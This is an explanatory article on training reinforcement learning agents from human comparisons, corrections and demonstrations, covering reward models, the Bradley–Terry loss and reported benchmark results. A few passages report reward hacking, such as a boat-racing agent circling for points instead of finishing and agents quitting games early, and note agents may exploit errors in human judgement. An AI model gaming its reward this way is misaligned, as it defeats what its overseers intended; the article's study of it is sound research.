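# Fine-Tuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents from Human Feedback: Methods and Reported Results

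## What does it mean to fine-tune an agent from human feedback?

Fine-tuning an agent from human feedback means taking a neural network that can already act in a video game, a physics simulation or a robot's body, and continuing to train its existing weights on people's judgements or corrections. The feedback supplies what the earlier training lacked, usually information about how people want the task done. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that has learned general skills in simulation and then enters a new home. The robot has to put things where its owners keep them and avoid behaviour they dislike, which no manufacturer could program in advance because households differ.

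A smaller example is enough for the vocabulary. Suppose a robot arm has learned to close a drawer, and slams it every time.

### Rewards, values and advantages

The agent here is the program that controls the arm, and its environment is the drawer and everything around it. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, the angles of its joints) and chooses an action (a motor command), and the environment changes in response. The policy is the network that maps each observation to a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number after each action, called the reward. Training works by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. "Deep" just means that the method uses neural networks. The policy after this initial training, before any human feedback, is called the base policy.

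Training maximises the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward that arrives h steps from now counts for γ^h of its full size. The value function V(s) estimates the return the agent can expect from situation s if it carries on with its current policy. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the same estimate for an agent that takes action a first. The difference between them is the advantage:

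A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains advantage as how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that situation.

Suppose a programmer gives the arm a reward of 1 when the drawer shuts and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. A hard shove shuts the drawer at once and earns the full 1. A gentle push takes three steps, so its reward is worth only 0.9² = 0.81. If the policy shoves four times out of five, V is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.962. The shove then has an advantage of +0.038 and the gentle push one of −0.152, so further training makes the arm slam the drawer more often. Nobody asked for this behavior, which results from the discount. If the owner's disapproval counts as −0.5 for each slam, the shove is worth 0.5 and V drops to 0.562. The advantages then change sign,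 to −0.062 for the shove and +0.248 for the gentle push. Much of the work on human feedback is about how to get that −0.5, or an equivalent signal, from people who could never have stated it as a number.

Algorithms also differ in which experience they learn from. On-policy algorithms use only what the current policy has just done and then throw it away. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, on-policy training is usually the more stable of the two, while off-policy training gets more out of the same data. That matters on a real arm, where every attempt costs time and wear. Human feedback complicates the use of stored experience, though. If the owner's opinion changes what counts as good, a thousand old slams still sit in the buffer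 with a score of 1 beside them. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, an off-policy method, deal with this by recalculating the reward for all stored experience whenever their reward model changes. (A reward model is a network trained on human feedback to predict how good a piece of behaviour is.)

### Why a written reward is often missing or wrong

For the drawer, a programmer could add a penalty for speed. Rewards for other tasks are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A hand-written reward would have to compute "clean" or "scrambled" from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. Even when a formula exists, measuring its terms can be expensive. Lee and colleagues point to earlier projects that needed accelerometers to detect an opening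 door, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects.

The other problem is that a reward can mislead the agent. Rewarding only final success matches the goal, but it often gives the agent too little to learn from. An arm that begins with random movements may never shut the drawer. So programmers add smaller rewards along the way, which researchers call reward shaping, and these can change what the best behaviour is. The standard example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). As DeepMind (2020) retells it, the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it ended up circling to hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Behaviour like this, which scores high on the training reward but is not what people wanted, is called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues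 cite another case, in which agents leave a game early to avoid losing points.

Human feedback removes the need to write the goal down. It is disputed whether it also eliminates reward hacking. The same survey notes that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement just as it exploits errors in a formula.

### Where the base policy comes from

The most direct kind of initial training is behavioural cloning. A person performs the task, and the policy learns from recorded examples to predict the person's action given each observation, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. This needs no reward and no practice in the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to fly down a forest trail this way, using pictures from cameras on a hiker.

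Cloning has a well-known weakness, compounding error. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation that no demonstrator encountered, which makes its next action worse and takes it further from the demonstrations. If every demonstration began with the gripper square to the drawer, an arm that arrives at an angle has no example to copy. The quality of the demonstrations also limits the result, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. These are good reasons to follow cloning with another kind of training. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), for instance, a robot policy first learns from a limited set of expert demonstrations. A second network then learns a correction to add to each cloned action, through reinforcement learning with human interventions. The paper calls this fine-tuning, which is a somewhat loose use of the term because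 the weights trained in this stage belong to the second network.

A base policy can also come from reinforcement learning on a written reward, such as a game's score or the distance a simulated body covers. This takes far more practice but needs no demonstrator, and the resulting policy can exceed human performance. Zhang and colleagues mention a Go program that learned entirely by itself and beat an earlier one that had started by imitating expert players. However, the policy inherits every flaw in the reward, as happened with the slamming arm and the boat. Feedback then has to change how the agent performs a task it can already do.

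Exploration without any reward from the task is the least obvious option. Lee and colleagues use it because an untrained agent moves at random, and a person shown two clips (short stretches of recorded behaviour) of random twitching can say little about which is better. Their agent therefore spends its first phase collecting a novelty bonus, which grows with the distance between its current state and the nearest of the states it has already stored. An arm trained this way would wave, reach, bump into the drawer and perhaps pull it open, with no preference for any of these. A person's first judgements are then about behaviour that is at least worth judging.

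### What people are asked for

The simplest scheme would replace the reward function with a person who scores every action. Christiano and colleagues rule this out because deep reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much human time to score. The usual kinds of feedback are meant to take less of it.

In a comparison, a person watches two clips and says which is better. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. They could also answer that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. People do not need to be able to do the task to compare clips, or to keep a consistent rating scale in mind, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency than absolute ratings do.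 But each answer gives very little information. If the owner prefers the second drawer clip, the answer does not show whether the noise, the speed or the angle of the wrist decided it, so a reward model trained on few labels may learn the wrong cause.

Evaluative feedback is approval or disapproval of behaviour as it happens, typically given with a button for each. Because it attaches to a particular moment, there is less guessing about what the person meant to praise, but the meaning of the praise is more ambiguous. When the owner presses "good" as the arm slows down, they could be scoring this instant (a reward), predicting that the arm is on the right course (a value), or saying that this beats its usual behaviour (an advantage). Zhang and colleagues show that researchers have built algorithms on each interpretation. TAMER, for example, treats feedback as a value, and COACH treats it as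 an advantage.

The way people give feedback complicates the choice. A trainer may warmly praise a slightly gentler push at first, then stop once the arm does it every time. Trainers also differ in whether they mostly reward or mostly punish. Even the meaning of silence varies. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, the researchers could change what a trainer's silence meant by changing the instructions.

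Corrections require the most from the person giving feedback. When the robot arm is about to slam the drawer, the person takes control and closes it properly. They must be present, react quickly and be able to do the task. Kaufmann and colleagues call this an intervention, and keep "correction" for an improved version supplied after the agent has finished. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction more broadly, as any change that turns an imperfect stretch of behaviour into a better one, whether the person pushes the robot into position or specifies a better action. The learner gets an example of what to do in the kind of situation where its policy fails, and the interruption is evidence that the preceding behaviour was bad. Methods differ in whether they learn from the example or the interruption.

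Most work on agents that already have some skill uses comparisons, evaluative feedback or corrections. Researchers have also tried many other signals, including written comments, facial expressions, brain activity and mouse-drawn curves that rate a recording moment by moment.

### The common loop

Whatever the feedback, training goes round the same cycle:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the system records what happens.
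2. People compare clips, approve or disapprove, or take over.
3. An algorithm updates the policy, either directly or by first fitting a reward model to the feedback and then running ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's predictions.
4. The agent acts again with the changed policy.

With a reward model, these steps can run at the same time. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent practises while people answer and the reward model trains, so a slow answer does not hold up the practice. A method built on live corrections cannot work this way, because the person has to be there while the arm moves.

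Repeating the feedback matters because the agent's behaviour changes during training. Once the robot arm stops slamming the drawer, it may start closing it so softly that it never latches, which nobody has yet judged. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The drawback is that the agent has to learn from a reward that changes as the reward model learns.

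This loop doesn't require a base policy. Kaufmann and colleagues' generic version starts from randomly generated behaviour, as do many well-known experiments. Starting from a competent policy gives people sensible behaviour to judge from the beginning, but training on a new objective can make the agent lose skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a robot arm that learns only that slamming a drawer is bad can stop closing the drawer and hover beside it instead.

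People also work outside the loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and stresses that a project may return to an earlier phase when evaluation reveals a fault. Inside the loop, many studies replace the person with a simulated labeller, a program that compares clips, usually by looking up which one earned more of the written reward.

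### The usual test environments

Atari games are about 60 old console games in which the agent typically sees the screen's pixels and the score serves as the written reward. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which researchers teach jointed bodies to walk, run or hop. Meta-World is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer. The D4RL datasets are recordings of behaviour, mostly from simulated robots, that let researchers train a policy without new interaction. In 3D games such as Minecraft, the agent sees only part of its surroundings at a time. Real robot arms add wear, delay and the risk of breakage, and they have no score unless someone builds a way to measure it.

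### Origins

Learning from human rewards is older than deep learning. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, put a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let users reward or punish its actions. Between May and October 2000, it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, but its average reward fell, partly because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people train a Tetris player with simple reward signals, and by its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. These early systems worked on small problems or used hand-chosen features. The step to deep networks came in 2017, when Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, in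 *Deep TAMER*, used live feedback to train an agent that learned from the pixels of an Atari game. That same year, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated MuJoCo robots, using human comparisons that covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

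## How is a reward learned from people's comparisons?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons. The model scored every step the agents took, so the comparisons needed to cover only a small part of the agents' experience. Much later work on fine-tuning builds on this design, but the 2017 experiments involved no fine-tuning. Every policy started from random weights and had to learn to walk or play from the comparisons alone.

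### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run in parallel. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward model's predictions. Because these predictions keep changing, the researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had worked with changing rewards in earlier studies. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the simulated robots. They also gave the agents a bonus for varied actions, because an agent that keeps repeating the same actions may never encounter the changed rewards.

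The second process takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person to compare. A clip lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds for Atari (25 steps). People made comparisons most often at the start of training. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained policy moving aimlessly, and the rate of questions then fell. This gave the agent a usable reward early and left some labels for later behaviour.

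The third process fits the reward model to the answers. For the robots, the model was a small network with two layers of 64 units that took the current observation and action as input. For Atari, it was an image network that took the last four frames. The Atari model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old answers did not outweigh those about new behaviour. It also trained on the first comparisons before the policy began to learn, which made the policy less likely to settle into behaviour based on an untrained model's predictions.

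### The Bradley–Terry model

An answer ranks two clips, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each step. An assumption about how people choose connects the two. Suppose every clip has a positive strength w, and a person picks clip 1 over clip 2 with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength:

P(1 over 2) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

A clip three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues set the strength to exp(R), where R is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. The exponential keeps the strength positive even when the rewards are negative. Substituting it, and then dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁), gives:

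P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

So the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

In the robot arm example, if the reward model gives a clip of a gentle push a total reward of 2 and a clip of a slam a total of 1, the predicted probability that the owner prefers the gentle push is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.731.

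Adding up rewards assumes that people give every moment in the clip the same weight and ignore whatever the behaviour would have led to after the clip ended. Suppose the arm backs away from a nearly closed drawer in one clip and reaches steadily towards an open one in another. Neither clip shows the drawer being shut, so if that is the only thing rewarded, both totals are zero. The formula then predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, though most would pick the second. *SP3O* (2026) describes an alternative from 2022, the regret-based model, in which people add up advantages instead of rewards. This model would correctly predict the preference for the second clip, but it assumes that the person understands the environment well enough to know what each action leads to.

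### The loss, and what one wrong answer does to it

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 over 1)]

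The sum runs over all the comparisons. When the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. A tie sets both to ½, which pulls the two clips' totals closer together. The system discards any pair the person could not compare. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting it this way is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

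In the drawer example, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the owner picks the gentle push, and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the owner picks the slam. If the owner picks the gentle push, the gradient update raises the predicted reward for every step of that clip and lowers it for every step of the slam, with the same strength of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. One comparison doesn't show which step mattered. Over many comparisons, though, judgements of whole clips produce a reward for single steps, because features that people care about keep appearing in the preferred clips, while incidental features appear in both preferred and rejected clips and their updates roughly cancel.

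People also press the wrong key sometimes, however obvious the right answer is. The plain formula has no room for this, because its error probability shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the clips:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

For the drawer, this lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.731 to 0.708. The adjustment matters much more when the model is confident. If the gap is 10 and the person picks the worse clip by accident, the plain formula gives that answer a probability of 0.000045, so the loss is 10. The adjusted formula gives every answer a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss cannot exceed −ln 0.05, which is about 3. The effect on training differs even more than the losses do. At a gap of 10, the plain formula needs about 22,000 correct answers on similar pairs to balance the pull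 of one wrong answer, while the formula with the 10% assumption needs only 19.

### Why the rewards need normalising

The loss does not fully determine the reward model's outputs. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so the prediction of which clip a person will prefer doesn't change. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

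Comparisons also do little to fix the reward's scale. Doubling all the rewards in the drawer example makes the totals 4 and 2 and moves the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, so the labels do favour some scales over others, but which scale they favour depends on how consistent the labeller is. *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), includes this consistency in the formula by multiplying the reward by a "rationality constant" β. Choices are random at β = 0 and become perfectly consistent as β grows. Doubling the reward while halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. A careful labeller and a careless one with identical tastes would thus produce rewards of different sizes.

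The reinforcement learning algorithm is sensitive to the size of the predicted rewards, because its learning rate and its bonus for varied actions suit rewards of a particular magnitude. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The smaller value let them keep the Atari algorithm settings that worked with the real game score.

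Normalising fixes the reward's zero point and unit, but many different step-by-step rewards can still produce the same ranking of clips. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) narrows the choice by adding penalties to the loss for large rewards and for sudden jumps between neighbouring steps. The penalty on jumps assumes that people's approval changes smoothly, which would be wrong for an event such as dropping a glass.

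### Several reward models, and which clips to show

A single reward model doesn't show when its predictions are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on its own random sample of the answers, in which some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. They normalised each model's output separately, so that none would dominate because of its scale, and used the average as the reward. For each model, they held back about 37% of the data as a check. They adjusted the penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

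The system also uses the three models to choose which comparisons to ask for. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each model predict the winner, and shows people the pairs on which the predictions vary most, because another answer would probably add little information where the models all agree. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) calculates the variance simply as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favour clip 1. With three models, the variance is 0.22 for a two-to-one split and 0 for a unanimous vote.

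If all three models predict a probability of 0.5, they don't disagree, so the system skips the pair. This is sensible because the clips may be equally good, and a person's choice between them would then be close to random. If the system instead selected pairs with probabilities near 0.5, it would keep selecting pairs like this.

It is less clear how much this selection helps. Christiano and colleagues called their version a crude approximation, and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that disagreement beat random choice on a simulated running robot, starting from 25, 50 or 100 comparisons, and did best with 50. The suggested reason is that 25 answers are too few to train models whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without selection.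 This was one task with three runs per setting. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout, on the grounds that it reliably gave the best policies among the schemes in *B-Pref*. But Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found only a modest gain from an uncertainty-based rule and went back to uniform sampling, which is simpler and covers a wide range of behaviour. Selection seems worth trying when labels are scarce, but it can't be relied on to remove the need for most of them.

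Researchers are still looking for better ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the separate models with one. The method first trains the network on a few answers and finds the main directions in which its weights moved. It then keeps a probability distribution over positions along those directions, updates it after every new answer, and uses that distribution to choose the next question.

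### How well the 2017 method worked

In the main experiments, the researchers tested whether human comparisons could replace a written reward, which they hid from the agent. They used eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Labelling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. As baselines, the researchers trained some agents on the written reward and others on answers from a simulated labeller.

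The agent could have picked up clues about the goal from elsewhere, so the researchers removed them. They covered the score on the Atari screen. They also stopped robot episodes from ending when the robot fell over, because an early ending already gives away that falling is bad. (This change has a side benefit. When episodes can end early, an arbitrary constant in the learned reward can encourage the agent to drag them out or cut them short.)

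The contractors who did most of the labelling had fairly exact instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to judge first by whether its centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tie-breaker. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes before judging it. These instructions make the comparison with the written reward fair, but they also mean that the contractors were passing on a goal the researchers had already put into words, which is easier than teaching an agent a preference that nobody has spelled out.

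On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the written reward, though learning from predicted rewards tended to be less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than with the written reward. The researchers suggest this may be because the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward, so the agent gets useful guidance sooner.

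The Atari games were harder. With simulated labels, agents matched or came close to agents trained on the game score on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, and eventually got near them on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. Human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse on most games. They clearly failed on Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the game score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas people favoured any progress towards overtaking.

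These results with human labels come from one run per task, while the other agents' results are averages of three or five runs. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the labels instead of a contractor. The broad pattern is convincing, but small differences on any one task are weak evidence.

The method is most useful where no written reward exists. The researchers taught Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Another 800 taught Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 taught an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers labelled these comparisons themselves and presented the results as video, since there was no score to measure against. They also calculated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of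 labelling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

### Which parts mattered

The researchers removed or changed parts of the method one at a time and retrained with simulated labels to see what each part contributed. The agents performed badly when the researchers gathered all the labels at the start.

On the robot tasks, comparing single steps instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of answers. With longer clips, the model learned more per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge them. People needed some time to understand what was happening even in a short clip, and beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip in that proportional range.

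Another experiment replaced comparisons with scores by training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that the exact total is hard to predict. In Atari, where the training setup kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. The test gave scores an advantage they would not have in practice, because a program supplied them without error. People also give comparisons more consistently than scores, which is the main reason for using comparisons, but a test with simulated labels cannot measure this.

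### What newer reward models changed

The loss has hardly changed since 2017, though the network that produces the clip totals has changed more. Nayak et al. and Adikari et al. both still fit Bradley–Terry probabilities with cross-entropy in 2026.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) questioned the original model's assumptions that the reward at each step depends only on what is happening at that moment and that every step counts equally. They used a transformer, a network that relates each item in a sequence to the others. It uses the clip up to each step to predict that step's reward r, and the whole clip to predict the step's weight w. The clip's total becomes the weighted sum Σ w × r, which goes into the usual formula. If the weights are all 1 and the network ignores history, this is the same as the 2017 model.

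The researchers themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each set of recordings, and trained policies on the recordings without new practice. Each row of the table averages results over four datasets. The first two rows show scores scaled against an expert's, and the last shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks | Per-step reward model | Preference Transformer | Written reward |
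|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm tasks | 72.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes, where the agent's direction of travel matters, and small for the robot arm. A double backflip illustrates the reason, because rewarding exactly two rotations requires a count of the rotations already made, and a single moment does not contain that count. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach the Hopper robot this move, which an agent with a per-step reward model failed to learn.

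Other designs deal with disagreement between people. A single reward model trained on everybody's answers has to average them, even when half the labellers want speed and the other half want stability. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts four reward predictors on top of a shared transformer, and another network decides how much weight each predictor gets for a given clip. On walking and running tasks with labels from 100 people, policies trained this way averaged 84.3, against 77.4 with a single transformer and 60.7 with a per-step model. On Meta-World tasks with only ten labellers, the four predictors did only slightly better than the single transformer, at 74.6% against 73.4%. On the window-closing task, where people hardly disagreed, the simple per-step model did best. The extra predictors seem to be worth adding only when labellers want different things.

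When users differ that much, it may be better to train separate policies for them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into groups with similar tastes and train one reward model and one policy for each group. Their system first learns a general description of the robot's movements from unlabelled recordings, so that it can learn more from the few labels each user gives. Each label rates a single clip as good or bad. For the reward model, they use the 2017-style per-step network, which they still call the standard design.

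Nayak and colleagues ask labellers to tick reasons for each preference, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and train the reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons. This addresses a long-standing weakness of comparisons, which don't show why a person preferred one option. After 350 comparisons, adding the learned reward to the hand-written one raised a simulated off-road robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This gain is from the learned reward as a whole, so we can't tell how much the reasons contributed.

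The largest change is to train one reward model for many robots and tasks. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained model that handles images and text, and trains it further on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and a written instruction, the model estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame, and this estimate is the reward. Comparisons are a secondary prediction task during training, and people don't have to make them. The system builds the pairs automatically by matching a successful attempt with a failed one, or a normal video with one in which part of the action runs backwards.

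Those comparisons made the final rewards much better at ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, rewards trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. Failed attempts are hard to use otherwise, because it is unclear how much progress a robot has made when it drops the cup halfway.

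General-purpose models without this kind of specialised training give less accurate rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots, and a relatively small one trained specifically to give rewards was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general models. The general models' errors were large and varied across robots and scenes. Even small reward errors could noticeably affect what a policy learned.

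## How much human feedback does initial training save?

People can only judge the behaviour an agent produces, and a reward model learns very little about drawers from two clips of an untrained robot arm twitching near one. For each robot task, Christiano and colleagues used 175 of the 700 comparisons on clips of untrained behaviour.

On some tasks the agent never gets past this stage. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an agent up to 6,800 comparisons on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past several obstacles before scoring, but it made no progress. Random play earns no points, so a simulated labeller that compares scores keeps returning ties. Even a clear answer provides at most one bit of information, and the researchers estimate that a person can provide a few hundred bits per hour. *OPRIDE* (2026)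 adds that accurate rewards for poor behaviour are of little use because they don't help to find the best policy.

### Copying demonstrations first

Ibarz and colleagues' solution was to show the agent a few recorded games before asking anyone to compare clips. Their full procedure has seven steps:

1. An expert game tester records between three and nine episodes of the game.
2. The policy trains on these recordings alone, for 20,000 batches.
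3. The policy plays the game, and the system draws 500 random pairs of clips from its play for labelling.
4. In some experiments, the system also makes 1,000 labelled pairs by itself. It matches each of the 1,000 clips from step 3 with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one.
5. The reward model trains on all these labels for 50,000 batches.
6. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
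7. The main loop runs for 500 rounds. In each one the agent plays 100,000 steps, the labeller compares new clips, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. The number of questions per round falls over time.

The agent trains on the same demonstrations twice because of the loss used by its learning algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). The network estimates a Q-value for every action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. One part of the loss penalizes the network unless the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than any other. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.6, the gap is 0.6 too small, so this part of the loss is 0.6. It needs no rewards, and it is enough to produce a policy whose clips are worth comparing. Another part makes the Q-values consistent with the rewards. In step 2 the reward model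 is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so this part adds little more than noise. By step 6 the reward model has been trained, so its rewards are informative enough for this part to be useful.

The demonstrations then stay in the replay buffer permanently, and the pull towards the expert's actions never switches off.

The researchers tested this on nine Atari games, mostly with a simulated labeller, using 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. They report that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In six games, the combined method beat imitation at all four label counts.

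That result shows the value of adding comparisons to demonstrations. To see what the demonstrations save, we have to compare agents with and without them. These are the scores after 6,800 simulated labels, for the six games that Christiano and colleagues had also used:

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | With demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
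| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Among the original games, only Qbert benefited much from initial training. The large gains came in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, which the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. With demonstrations and automatic labels, the agent scored 3,000 on Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 on Private Eye, where it had made no progress with comparisons alone. It scored 35,000 on Hero, where extra labels made no difference without demonstrations. The paper also describes the agents as superhuman on Pong and Enduro, but the human standard on Pong was low, since the demonstrator lost by eight points on average.

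The researchers estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations took between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Qbert) at normal playing speed. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest label budget did better than one with all 6,800 labels and no demonstrations, using about three hours of human time instead of nine. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, gave a significant improvement.

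In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance. The expert drove poorly, and training kept pulling the agent back towards that driving even after it had learned to do better. More labels raised the agent's score only when it had no demonstrations. When the researchers phased out the pull towards the expert, results improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Comparisons hurt performance in Private Eye, where points are so rare that most pairs are ties. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons did much worse than agents that only imitated the demonstrations. The automatic labels fixed this, presumably because they gave the reward model clear differences to learn from. In Breakout, the same labels lowered the score because the demonstrator never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

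### Exploring before the first question

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task using the agent's own controls. PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, needs no person at all in its first phase. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with a reward for novelty:

r(s) = ln ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of the current state s among all the states in the replay buffer. The formula comes from a way of estimating entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread out. When they are well spread, neighbours are far apart. A state at a distance of 0.5 from its k-th nearest neighbour gets a reward of −0.7, and one at a distance of 0.05 gets −3.0, before the system rescales these numbers. If the robot arm stays in one corner, it fills that corner with stored states, so the distances there shrink and the arm gets a higher reward for moving elsewhere.

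After this phase the comparisons begin, and PEBBLE relabels its stored experience each time the reward model changes. Relabeling also makes the exploration steps, which originally carry only a novelty score, useful for training the policy. For example, if the arm accidentally bumped the drawer shut while exploring, that experience becomes an example of success once the owner has answered some questions about drawers.

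With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the written reward in three walking and running tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method could not match its own counterpart trained on the written reward with 1,400 labels, and on some tasks not even with 2,100. Lee and colleagues then tested relabelling and exploration on a four-legged walker. Relabelling improved results significantly, and adding exploration improved them further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

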